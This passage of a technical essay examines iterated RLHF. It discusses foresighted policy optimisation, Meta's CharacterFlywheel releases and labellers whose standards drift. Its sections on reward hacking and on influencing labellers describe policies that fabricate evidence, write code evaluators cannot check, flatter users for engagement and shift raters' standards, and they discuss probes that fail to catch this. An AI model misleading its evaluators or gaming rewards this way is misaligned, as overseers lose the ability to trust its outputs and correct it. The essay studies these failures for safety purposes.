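Language models sample varied responses, so their judges are trained on responses that cover more than one direction. The proof is best read as describing an extreme form of the loss of variety that kept some continued policies from recovering in Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment.

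### Judge size and memory

The steering term also disappears when the judge can represent the true values exactly and has enough data to learn them. Its error after retraining is then zero on every response, so its loss has no slope on any single response. Every influence is therefore zero, and foresight adds nothing. The danger comes from judges that are too simple or that learn from too little past data.

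Gauthier and colleagues tested both conditions in a simulation with a small neural network as the judge. The policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, and the true value was a smooth peak of height 10. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 training steps, then the judge received five new points with their exact true values. The judge trained on a buffer of only the latest 50 points, from the last ten iterations. Under ordinary training, the policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. With a correction based on the steering term, it reached the peak. Both results held across five random seeds.

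They then reran ordinary training with different judges. Widening the original judge's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each largely eliminated the collapse, with the buffer still at 50 points. Enlarging the small judge's buffer from one point to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every past point brought the policy close to the peak. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' experiment, where old comparisons also helped.

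A developer may be able to avoid this kind of collapse with a larger judge or a longer memory, without changing how the policy trains. Nobody knows how large a judge of human preferences would have to be, though. Some steering probably remains in real systems, but we can't tell how much from the simulation.

### A loop can settle in the wrong place

The hedging example ended with a policy and a judge that no longer changed. This situation is familiar in the theory of *performative prediction*, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed in *Performative Prediction* (2020) for models that influence the data they later learn from. A 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with the same main title, gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it.

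The theory separates two kinds of solution. If $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the data that appear after someone deploys a model with weights $\theta$, then

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}\in\arg\min_\theta\,\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{stable}})),\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}\in\arg\min_\theta\,\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta)).$$

A stable model is the best fit to the data that it helped produce. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it helps produce, which makes it the leader's solution to a Stackelberg game. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. In the hedging example, never hedging is stable, but the optimum is to hedge only where there is doubt.

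Repeated retraining converges to a stable point if $\epsilon b/m$ is below one, where $\epsilon$ is how strongly the data shift when the model changes, $b$ is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to the data, and $m$ is the least curvature of the loss. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most this ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, four rounds remove at least 93.75% of the distance. The theorem guarantees only convergence to a stable point, and a better model may exist elsewhere. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects this theory to the retraining of language models.

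A developer who sees scores level off after several rounds has therefore learned that the loop is close to stable, but can't tell from the loop's own data whether the result is good.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the steering term back into training and call the method *foresighted policy optimisation*, or FPO. The exact term requires the inverse of the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every weight in the judge, so computing it for a large network is impractical. They simplify by treating the Hessian as the identity matrix, using the response's own gradient in place of the average $\bar g$, and using the current judge in place of the retrained one. For a judge trained on squared error, the correction becomes

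$$-(r(y)-U(y))\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2.$$

The difference $r-U$ is how much the judge overrates a response. The squared gradient norm measures how far the judge's score for that response moves when the judge trains on it. Training lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones, with larger changes where the norm is larger.

Suppose, for example, that the gradient norm is 1 and the correction has a weight of 0.5. A response that the judge scores at 8 but is really worth 5 gets a corrected score of $8-0.5\times3=6.5$. Another, scored at 7 but worth 7.5, gets $7+0.5\times0.5=7.25$. The correction therefore moves the second response ahead of the first.

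The improvement comes from mixing the labeller's value $U$ into the judge's score $r$. If $c$ is the weight times the squared gradient norm, the formula rearranges to a corrected score of $(1-c)\,r+c\,U$. In the example $c=0.5$, so the policy trains on the average of the two. This version of FPO requires asking the labeller about every response, and a developer who could afford that would have little need for a judge.

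They therefore offer a second version that needs no extra labels. It estimates the correction from the change in the judge's score between two successive updates:

$$r_t(y)-r_{t-1}(y).$$

If the judge takes one small training step on a response, its score for that response changes by roughly the learning rate times the correction above. A falling score suggests the judge had been overrating the response. In practice, this *lookahead* version applies the estimate to responses the judge hasn't trained on, so it depends on the judge's errors on similar responses changing together. For judges trained on comparisons, both versions replace $r-U$ with the judge's overconfidence, which is the probability it gives to one response winning minus the labeller's probability.

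### The test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues tried both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight answers to one prompt, of at most 32 tokens each. Ordinary training selected the answer with the highest judge score, while FPO added its correction before selecting. The policy then trained to make the selected answer more probable. A frozen copy of the same Llama model, acting as the labeller, compared the selected answer with one it had written itself, and the judge trained on the result.

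The trained policies were tested on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that often invite a common misconception. Another AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers, which were not labeled by policy.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the labeller's preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
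| FPO using the labeller's preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 54.6% result matters most to developers because only the lookahead version could run without the labeller's preferences on every candidate answer. Its lead is small, with 30% of questions won, 25% lost and the rest tied. The paper's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The test accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for variation between training runs, because each method was trained only once.

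The estimate behind the lookahead version correctly identified whether the judge was overconfident or underconfident in about 93% of cases. The resulting correction changed which answer the policy trained on in 224 of the 500 iterations.

The 63.2% is harder to interpret because Gauthier and colleagues' labeller valued an answer by the probability the frozen Llama assigned to its text, averaged over tokens. This is a poor measure of whether the answer is true or helpful. It also favours text that the untrained policy would have been likely to write, since the two started as the same model. FPO with access to these values may have done better partly because it kept the policy closer to the original Llama. The paper doesn't test this by comparing that version of FPO with the untrained Llama.

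Some of the difference may also come from caution. In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary policy correctly answers that no common vaccine permanently modifies a person's DNA, but the policy trained with the labeller's preferences declines to answer. In another, the latter policy fails to name the United Arab Emirates from an easy description. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such refusals were. Qwen's instructions were to penalise confident falsehoods and didn't mention needless refusals. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which suggests they hadn't lost much general ability.

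This was a small test. The whole experiment took about ten hours, with the training on a single laptop.

### Where the theory and experiments part ways

The formula for the steering term assumes that the judge's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Without strong convexity, there may be several best judges, and the policy's effect on the retrained judge is then not clearly defined. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during the ten-dimensional simulation and found that it failed at all of them.

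The simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as one that used the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This is some reassurance about the simplification. But where the loss isn't convex, the inverse-Hessian formula may not describe how a retrained judge would move either, so the agreement doesn't prove that either correction is right.

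In the Llama experiment, the judge was a larger pretrained network, but only its final layer was trained, which makes its loss convex and brings it closer to the theory. But the theory assumes the judge retrains almost fully before the policy changes, and here the judge took one small step for every four prompts. Large production systems usually retrain the judge more fully, but its loss is far from convex. So the correction's success in simulation is better evidence for FPO than the derivation is, and neither is much evidence yet of how FPO would work on a large model trained on human labels.

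### When the labeller is wrong or can change

So far, $U$ has stood for the true value of a response, but in a real loop it is whatever the labeller reports. The full gradient leads the policy to maximise $U$, so foresight makes the policy follow a biased labeller more closely.

Suppose the judge correctly scores "100 °C" at 2 and a needlessly hedged version at 1. The labeller likes hedging and values the plain answer at 1 and the hedged one at 3. With the same weight and gradient norm as before, the corrected scores are 1.5 for the plain answer and 2 for the hedged one, so the correction reverses the right ranking. Once the judge has learned the labeller's preference, $r-U$ is zero and the correction vanishes, although the judge and the labeller are both wrong. This is shared drift as defined earlier, and FPO cannot detect it.

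A more troubling possibility is that the policy changes the labellers themselves. Gauthier and colleagues' model rules this out, since a response has the same value whatever the policy has done before. The policy can affect which responses the labeller sees but not what the labeller thinks of them. If the labels depend on the policy as well, so that $U$ becomes $U_\theta$, the slope of $F$ gains another term:

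$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\partial U_\theta(y)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

This term rewards any change in the policy that makes labellers score its responses higher, whether by teaching them something true or by lowering their standards. Training on the full gradient of such a loop would therefore favour influencing labellers. FPO with direct access to the labeller's values omits the term because it takes each value as given. The lookahead version could reintroduce part of it. If labellers come to like hedging more and the judge's score for it rises from 1 to 1.3, the lookahead formula adds a bonus for hedging, just as it would if the rise had corrected an error in the judge.

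Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show how strong this incentive can be in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one +100. If the system maximises Bob's ratings over more than two steps, its best strategy is always to expose him. Using only Bob's initial ratings removes the reward for changing him, but it also locks in whatever he believed at the start, so if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories.

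*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if background facts alone determine what it learns. A process that people can modify while it runs, such as retraining a judge on new human labels, will almost certainly fail even a weaker condition, which leaves an agent room to push the learning in a convenient direction.

These results are a reason to keep training short-sighted. *MONA* (2025) does this for a related problem, in which an agent games its reward over several steps of a task. It trains the agent only on the immediate reward for each action and leaves foresight to an overseer, whose approval reflects the action's likely consequences. FPO instead builds foresight into the policy's own training, which seems safe only to the extent that the policy cannot influence labellers' standards.

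Keeping training short-sighted is harder than it sounds, though. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, such as a news recommender that makes its users easier to predict. In its simplest reinforcement learning test, an agent chooses at every step whether to defect or cooperate. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses one point on the next step. Standard agents trained only on the immediate reward learned to defect, as intended.

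Krueger and colleagues then trained groups of these agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now cooperated, although each still trained only on its immediate reward, because selection had favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier choices. In a simulated news service, the same selection made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Moving agents between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit this way, mostly fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

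Iterated RLHF can select policies for their effect on labellers without anyone intending it. A developer who trains several policies, has labellers rate their responses for a few weeks and keeps the policy with the best ratings is selecting partly for good responses and partly for how the policy has influenced the labellers. This can happen even if every policy is trained with ordinary PPO against a frozen judge.

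## Fifteen model versions with human labels at Meta

Companies that run the loop in production rely on human annotators, continue for months and rarely publish the results of each round. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most detailed public account, and covers fifteen versions of a chat model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Retraining repeatedly brought the reward model back into agreement with Meta's annotators, and most versions raised user engagement. Version 12 did not, although the reward model had rated it above its predecessor by an unusually wide margin.

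The model plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta mainly wanted more people to chat and each person to chat more, so factual accuracy mattered less than it would for an assistant.

### From live chats to a new version

Meta released the fifteen versions 12 to 41 days apart. Earlier projects collected labels faster. Anthropic retrained roughly weekly in 2022, and *Llama 2* (2023), which describes an earlier Meta chat assistant, reports fourteen weekly batches of labels for five successive RLHF versions.

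Each round of CharacterFlywheel began with conversations from the version then in use. Before the public launch in July 2024, these came mainly from internal testers. Afterwards, Meta also sampled from millions of user chats. It removed chats that failed safety or privacy checks, thinned near-duplicates and limited each character to 3% of the sample.

Trained annotators then picked the more engaging response in each pair. In *static* annotation, they read an existing conversation and judged alternatives for its last response. In *interactive* annotation, they chatted with the character and judged each reply as it came. They also marked recurring stock phrases and false refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request.

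Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on all the comparisons so far. It restarted the policy from Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model, which it fine-tuned on high-scoring responses to recent messages before starting reinforcement learning. Keeping old comparisons and restarting the policy was also the best combination in Wolf and colleagues' simulated rounds. *Llama 2* gives another reason to keep old material. Its third RLHF version learned only from the second version's responses and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this.

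Finally, Meta ran a week-long A/B test, randomly assigning some users to the new version and others to the current one. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of days on which a user took part. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who took part at all.

### How quickly the judge went out of date

Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024, including batches that annotators labelled after a model was trained. In each cell below, the first number is the reward model's accuracy on static chats and the second is its accuracy on interactive ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

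| Judge's training data runs to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.572 / 0.503 | 0.558 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.513 |
| October | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | 0.557 / 0.510 | 0.555 / 0.521 |
| November | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | 0.619 / 0.546 |
| December | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

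The November judge scored 0.619 and 0.546 on the December batch, while the judge retrained with that batch scored 0.742 and 0.669. In 1,000 interactive comparisons, the November judge would be right 92 more times than it was wrong, and the retrained judge 338 more times.

By November, Meta's September judge agreed with annotators on new interactive chats exactly half the time, no better than chance. If Meta had kept using that judge without retraining it, training could still have raised the policy's score, but the higher score would not have been evidence that annotators preferred the new responses. The judge could presumably still tell a sensible reply from gibberish, but it could no longer pick the better of two replies from a recent policy, which further improvement requires.

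Low accuracy can also mean that the comparisons have become harder, as they did for Anthropic's judge. The final helpfulness judge in *Llama 2* matched annotators 80.7% of the time when they considered one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they found the difference negligible or were unsure. These near-ties made up a growing share of the data as the policy improved. The helpfulness judge averaged 63.2%, and the equivalent safety judge averaged 64.5%.

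Near-ties can't explain the gap in CharacterFlywheel, because the December judge did much better on the same batch. However, Nie and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test comparisons out of the judge's training data. If they didn't, the retrained judges' scores on their own batches are too high.

Disagreement between annotators lowers all these measured accuracies. In a separate experiment, three annotators labelled each pair. Training a judge on the pairs where all three agreed left its accuracy at 59.0% when tested against one randomly chosen annotator's label, but raised it from 66.8% to 70.9% on test pairs with unanimous labels. If a single label matches the consensus 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to the judge's, an accuracy of 54.6% corresponds to 59% agreement with the consensus, and 66.9% corresponds to 84%.

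The table also shows that accuracy dropped immediately and then stayed roughly level. The September judge scored 0.572 on October's static chats and 0.575 on December's, although Meta had released two more versions by then. If changes in the policy were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Each batch probably had its own peculiarities, such as its annotators or the conversations they saw.

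Retrained reward models were about as accurate on old batches as their predecessors, which suggests that annotators' standards hadn't reversed over these months. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines largely the same.

### Version 12

Meta's reward model overestimated progress even when freshly retrained. Before launch, Meta had both annotators and the reward model compare each new version with the previous one. Across versions 2 to 7, annotators preferred the new version 51.3% of the time on average. The reward model's average was 56.3%, and its figure was higher in all six rounds. Noise in the annotators' choices probably accounts for part of the difference, since it pulls their figure towards 50%. Anthropic had earlier found a similar mismatch between crowdworkers' ratings of successive policies and its reward model's predictions, reported in *Training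 a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

After launch, Meta calculated each new version's win rate under the reward model on two sets of conversations, one from users and one from internal testers. The table shows these win rates beside the A/B results. A dagger marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Version | Win rate, user chats | Win rate, internal chats | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
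|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73%† | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09%† | +3.8%† |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47%† | +18.2%† |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9%† |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12%† | +19.4%† |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8%† | +11.2%† |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0%† |

Version 12 came out on 25 November 2024. Its win rate on user chats was 70.7%, the highest of any version. On internal chats it was only 43.7%, so the reward model scored version 11 higher more often there. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues also describe a rise in emoji use that made responses seem formulaic and inauthentic.

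They diagnose overfitting to the user chats behind the reward model's training data, meaning that reinforcement learning had overoptimised the policy. Meta's second reward model, which compared the two responses directly instead of scoring them separately, did not detect the problem either. It favoured version 12 on user chats 66.8% of the time. Both reward models were trained on the same kind of labels and may have had the same errors.

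*Llama 2* had used a more independent check in 2023, also scoring its policies with a general reward model trained on public datasets. It found no divergence from human preferences and suggested that regular retraining might be the reason.

User reactions may have contributed to version 12's failure. Meta had trained smaller models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a response a thumbs up. People often gave a thumbs up as they said goodbye, when flattery was common. They seldom gave one to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured wordy answers. Nie and colleagues cite these biases and version 12's failure as reasons why they now use the predictors only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. This suggests that Meta had used them as a direct reward for version 12, though Nie and colleagues don't say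 so.

For versions 13 to 15, Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data mix to reduce emojis. It also capped reward-model win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. The cap works like early stopping, since it limits how far Meta can optimize a policy against the reward model before people label new responses.

Version 13 stayed under the 65% ceiling and raised depth by 19.4%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions did the same, but their appendix gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1% on user chats. Version 11 had also exceeded the ceiling. Versions 11 and 14 were two of the most successful releases, and strictly enforcing the ceiling would have blocked both along with version 12. The gap between the win rates better distinguishes version 12, which failed, from the other two. It was 27 points for version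 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Any exact threshold would be a guess, because only one failure is on record.

### Emojis and other habits

To catch superficial habits, Meta tracks features such as response length, formatting, emojis and phrases like "I feel like". It compares how often each one appears in chosen versus rejected responses, and in responses the reward model accepts versus rejects as training examples. It then checks the policy's own responses after each stage of training.

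If emojis appeared in 40% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, a judge could improve its accuracy by rewarding emojis. But you couldn't tell from the counts whether annotators liked the emojis or something that tended to come with them. One way Meta handles this is to discard pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis.

The numbers for version 12 are hard to reconcile with the written account. In the appendix to *CharacterFlywheel*, the share of responses with an emoji rises only from 15.9% in version 11 to 16.7% in version 12, the last version with a figure. Version 1 had 27.8%. A chart in the main text puts the change between versions 1 and 15 at 238.5%. This must be an increase, since a share can't fall by more than 100%, so version 15 used emojis more than three times as often as version 1 by the chart's measure. The two measures may use different test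 conversations. If the chart is right, Meta reduced emoji use from its peak but didn't bring it close to its original level.

Retraining the judge may not be enough to fix such a habit. In one experiment, Meta removed every emoji from the text that the judge scored, so the judge couldn't reward emojis directly. The policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute this to language models tending to copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation. Earlier versions of the model wrote many of those turns, so a habit could pass from one version to the next even if the judge didn't reward it.

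That explanation is plausible but not proven. The judge may still have rewarded an excitable tone that usually comes with emojis. Removing emojis from the conversation histories as well would have helped tell the two explanations apart, but Nie and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Who corrected the process

Nie and colleagues call their process "self-correcting" because bad metrics tended to recover within a few versions, though they add that this depends on comprehensive monitoring. The description fits Meta's whole organisation better than it fits the training loop, because after version 12 people compared the A/B result with the reward model's prediction, noticed the emojis, rewrote the guidelines and changed the data.

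This record doesn't show whether fresh samples alone would have corrected version 12, because Meta changed the guidelines while collecting new labels. If Meta had kept the old guidelines, the next batch would have shown whether annotators marked down the extra emojis without prompting. The change suggests that Meta didn't expect annotators to do so.

The new guidelines could also have affected the accuracy table, because annotators may have labelled part of the December batch under them. If so, some of the December judge's lead over the November judge came from learning the new rules rather than from training on newer responses. The effect was probably small, since the November judge predicted December's labels better than either earlier judge predicted the labels in the batch after its own.

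Meta found that the policy often answered Hindi speakers in English and that the reward model was biased towards English responses to Hindi prompts. It collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and added training examples based on real failures. On a difficult test set, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The new human labels corrected the bias, but Meta first had to identify the problem and ask for the right labels.

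### How much of the gain came from retraining

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement. Their appendix supports this for breadth and depth separately, with version 8 the exception for breadth and version 12 the exception for depth. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 raised both by amounts that chance would not easily explain.

These releases included changes besides retraining the reward model. Version 9 let users ask for images, and in a test against text-only chat, this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole release did. Version 10 could send images without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement in that release. In a separate test, switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%.

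The clearest evidence that recent data matters comes from an A/B test of the conversations used as prompts in reinforcement learning. Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on conversations from the latest model's traffic and the other on conversations from earlier versions. The policy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. This test measured the effect of recent prompts. Nie and colleagues report no policy trained against an out-of-date reward model, so the value of retraining the reward model remains unmeasured.

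Anthropic came closer to measuring it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from its initial model. It trained another on the same number of comparisons, with one-third from the initial model, one-third from a system that generated several responses and kept the one an early reward model scored highest, and the rest from RLHF policies. Anthropic then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

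This result supports the repair argument with real human labels and equal amounts of data. However, the crowdworkers who compared the policies did the same job as those who labelled the training data, so the result shows a better fit to crowdworkers' preferences. Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with those preferences.

### Engagement and endorsement

Meta's A/B tests provide evidence from people outside the annotation team. They can show when a judge has stopped predicting engagement, as they did with version 12, but not whether users approve of how the model keeps them engaged. Engagement depth would rise whether someone sent more messages because a character was good company, because it flattered them, or because it misunderstood and they had to repeat themselves. A one-week test would also miss anyone who came to regret the time they spent.

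In 2022, Anthropic raised a related concern about commercial uses of RLHF that train models for both user engagement and persuasion.

Nie and colleagues do report progress on a measure closer to endorsement. An AI judge checked how often responses broke the instructions that creators wrote for their characters, and the rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Following those instructions doesn't guarantee that the person chatting with the character is well served, but it does respect the creator's explicit request.

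The December reward model's accuracy of 0.742 measures its agreement with the people who labelled the December batch, under the guidelines they had at the time, so it can't settle the question of endorsement either.

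## When human labellers move with the policy

The gold judge in Wolf and colleagues' experiment had a fixed standard, and Meta's annotators seem to have stayed fairly consistent over a few months. But spending weeks reading a policy's responses may change how human labellers judge.

Suppose labellers in the hedging example picked the plain answer, "100 °C", in round one but the hedged answer in round four. This change could have happened in at least four ways.

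| Mechanism | Why labellers now pick the hedged answer |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | They still want plain answers to settled questions, but the policy now gives a convincing, false reason for doubt. |
| Criteria drift | After reading many answers, they have decided that a careful answer should always mention uncertainty. |
| Habituation | They have read so many hedges that a plain answer now seems abrupt. |
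| Rewritten guidelines | The developer has told them to accept hedges, because the current model hedges so often. |

The new judge learns to reward hedging in all four cases, but the remedies differ. More time and better sources would help a misled labeller but would not fix a rewritten guideline.

### Labellers misled by persuasive answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. It used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 per problem on average.

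For the reading task, the researchers trained one judge on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human verdicts to train a judge of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the people in their pilot study, who usually wrote two or three simple tests per program.

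Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions about a story, with three minutes per answer, and ten students who knew Python to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. The readers could consult the story, and the students could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer or program came from the policy before or after RLHF.

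| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judge | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general judge | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the answers were barely more correct than before. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise. In programming, laziness can't explain it either, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and still made more mistakes.

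Roughly half of the reading answers were correct, so at an error rate of 50% an evaluator's approval would carry no information about correctness. Evaluators came close to that rate with the general judge and exceeded it with the task-specific judge, where they were more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one. A new judge trained on the verdicts from the task-specific case would learn to prefer wrong answers.

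The trained reading policy misled people by fabricating believable evidence and making more consistent arguments. The programming policy wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. When Wen and colleagues instead trained policies directly on correctness, the policies improved and their remaining mistakes misled people much less often.

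### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The judges never saw the story. When the policy can't know the answer and the judge can't check it, training can improve the policy only by making its arguments more persuasive.

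Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general judge. They reproduced the original result in simulation using the original set-up: the judge's score rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave the policy and the judge the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since real evaluators can't check long documents either. But their paper doesn't mention limiting the information and presents the set-up as standard RLHF.

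In their summary, Chandna and colleagues also overstate their case by blaming the reward hacking entirely on the missing text. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so the change of model or prompts must account for part of the difference. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. This excludes a policy that stays at chance while becoming more convincing, even though it would mislead people just as Wen and colleagues feared.

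They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy. The programming set-up had milder faults. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

This critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It does much less to weaken a narrower finding that matters more for repeated rounds: people with the same instructions and time limits made more mistakes when judging one policy's answers than another's. Labeller accuracy therefore depends on the policy being judged, so a developer who measured it in round one can't assume it still holds in round four.

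Time pressure probably contributed. Reading a whole 5,000-token story, roughly 3,750 words, in three minutes requires a speed of 1,250 words a minute, several times the normal rate, so evaluators had to rely on the policy's argument. Professional labellers who check long reports or large programs may be in much the same position, even if the policy and judge have all the information they need.

Checking citations also takes longer than reading them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which still treats Wen and colleagues' result as the closest to its own subject, notes that people must check an answer to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced. Anthropic's crowdworkers often chose responses with dead links, apparently without checking them.

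An automatic detector would save the effort of checking, but the one Wen and colleagues tried, a *probe*, didn't work. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Probes of this kind almost perfectly identified the bad programs of a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on the RLHF policy. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* argues about its own probe, such a failure shows that the method didn't transfer to a new task. The model may still have an internal signal that another probe could find.

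Wen and colleagues trained each policy once and never retrained a judge on their evaluators' verdicts. They measured how a policy can corrupt the labels, but any claim about how those labels would have affected the next round of training is an inference.

### Criteria that change with the outputs

A labeller can also change their mind about what a good response is without making a factual mistake. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) report seeing this within a single session while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic graders. The developer lists criteria and marks some of a model's outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen searches for graders that reproduce those marks.

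Shankar and colleagues had nine people who build products with language models try their evaluation tool for up to 40 minutes. Most worked on outputs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Five changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model did. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

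For example, two participants began with the rule that everything the model extracted had to be a proper noun, and marked down any output that broke it. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to relax the rule so that only most of the items had to be proper nouns. They may have realised the original rule was too strict for the job, or they may have lowered their expectations to what GPT-3.5 could manage. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody graded the outputs of a better or worse model.

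People also read the same criterion differently. All the participants wanted a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted Nike extracted without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the "#" symbol and suited only the second participant.

Another participant twice gave a bad mark to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier marks. This hid their change of mind behind consistent labels, which developers often treat as a sign of quality.

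Shankar and colleagues argue that criteria may keep changing however long people spend grading, and that replacing the model could cause more drift. They support this with an analogy to courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. The conjecture is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Their participants graded one fixed batch of outputs, and no model trained on the grades. The study does show that people's criteria depend partly on the outputs they see, which in iterated RLHF come from the policy.

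### Familiar styles and rewritten rules

Habituation differs from criteria drift in that labellers wouldn't report any change. They would still say they disliked needless hedging, but they would notice it less after a month of reading responses that all contained some. Repeated exposure could also have the opposite effect, since a phrase people like at first can annoy them by the hundredth time. Observing either effect would require following the same evaluators through successive versions of a model, which neither Wen and colleagues nor Shankar and colleagues did.

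Changes to the guidelines are much easier to trace, because the developer writes them down. Meta's new rules on emojis were an attempt at correction, but a developer could just as easily make a habit of the current model the preferred style. Developers can measure the effect of a rewrite by having labellers judge the same pairs of responses under the old and new guidelines.

Guidelines may often be rewritten because the criteria of the people who write them have drifted. Shankar and colleagues' participants were developers, the kind of people who write instructions for others. If reading a model's outputs changes what such people consider acceptable, they can pass that change on through their next guidelines to hundreds of labellers who haven't changed their own minds.

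### When user approval entered the reward

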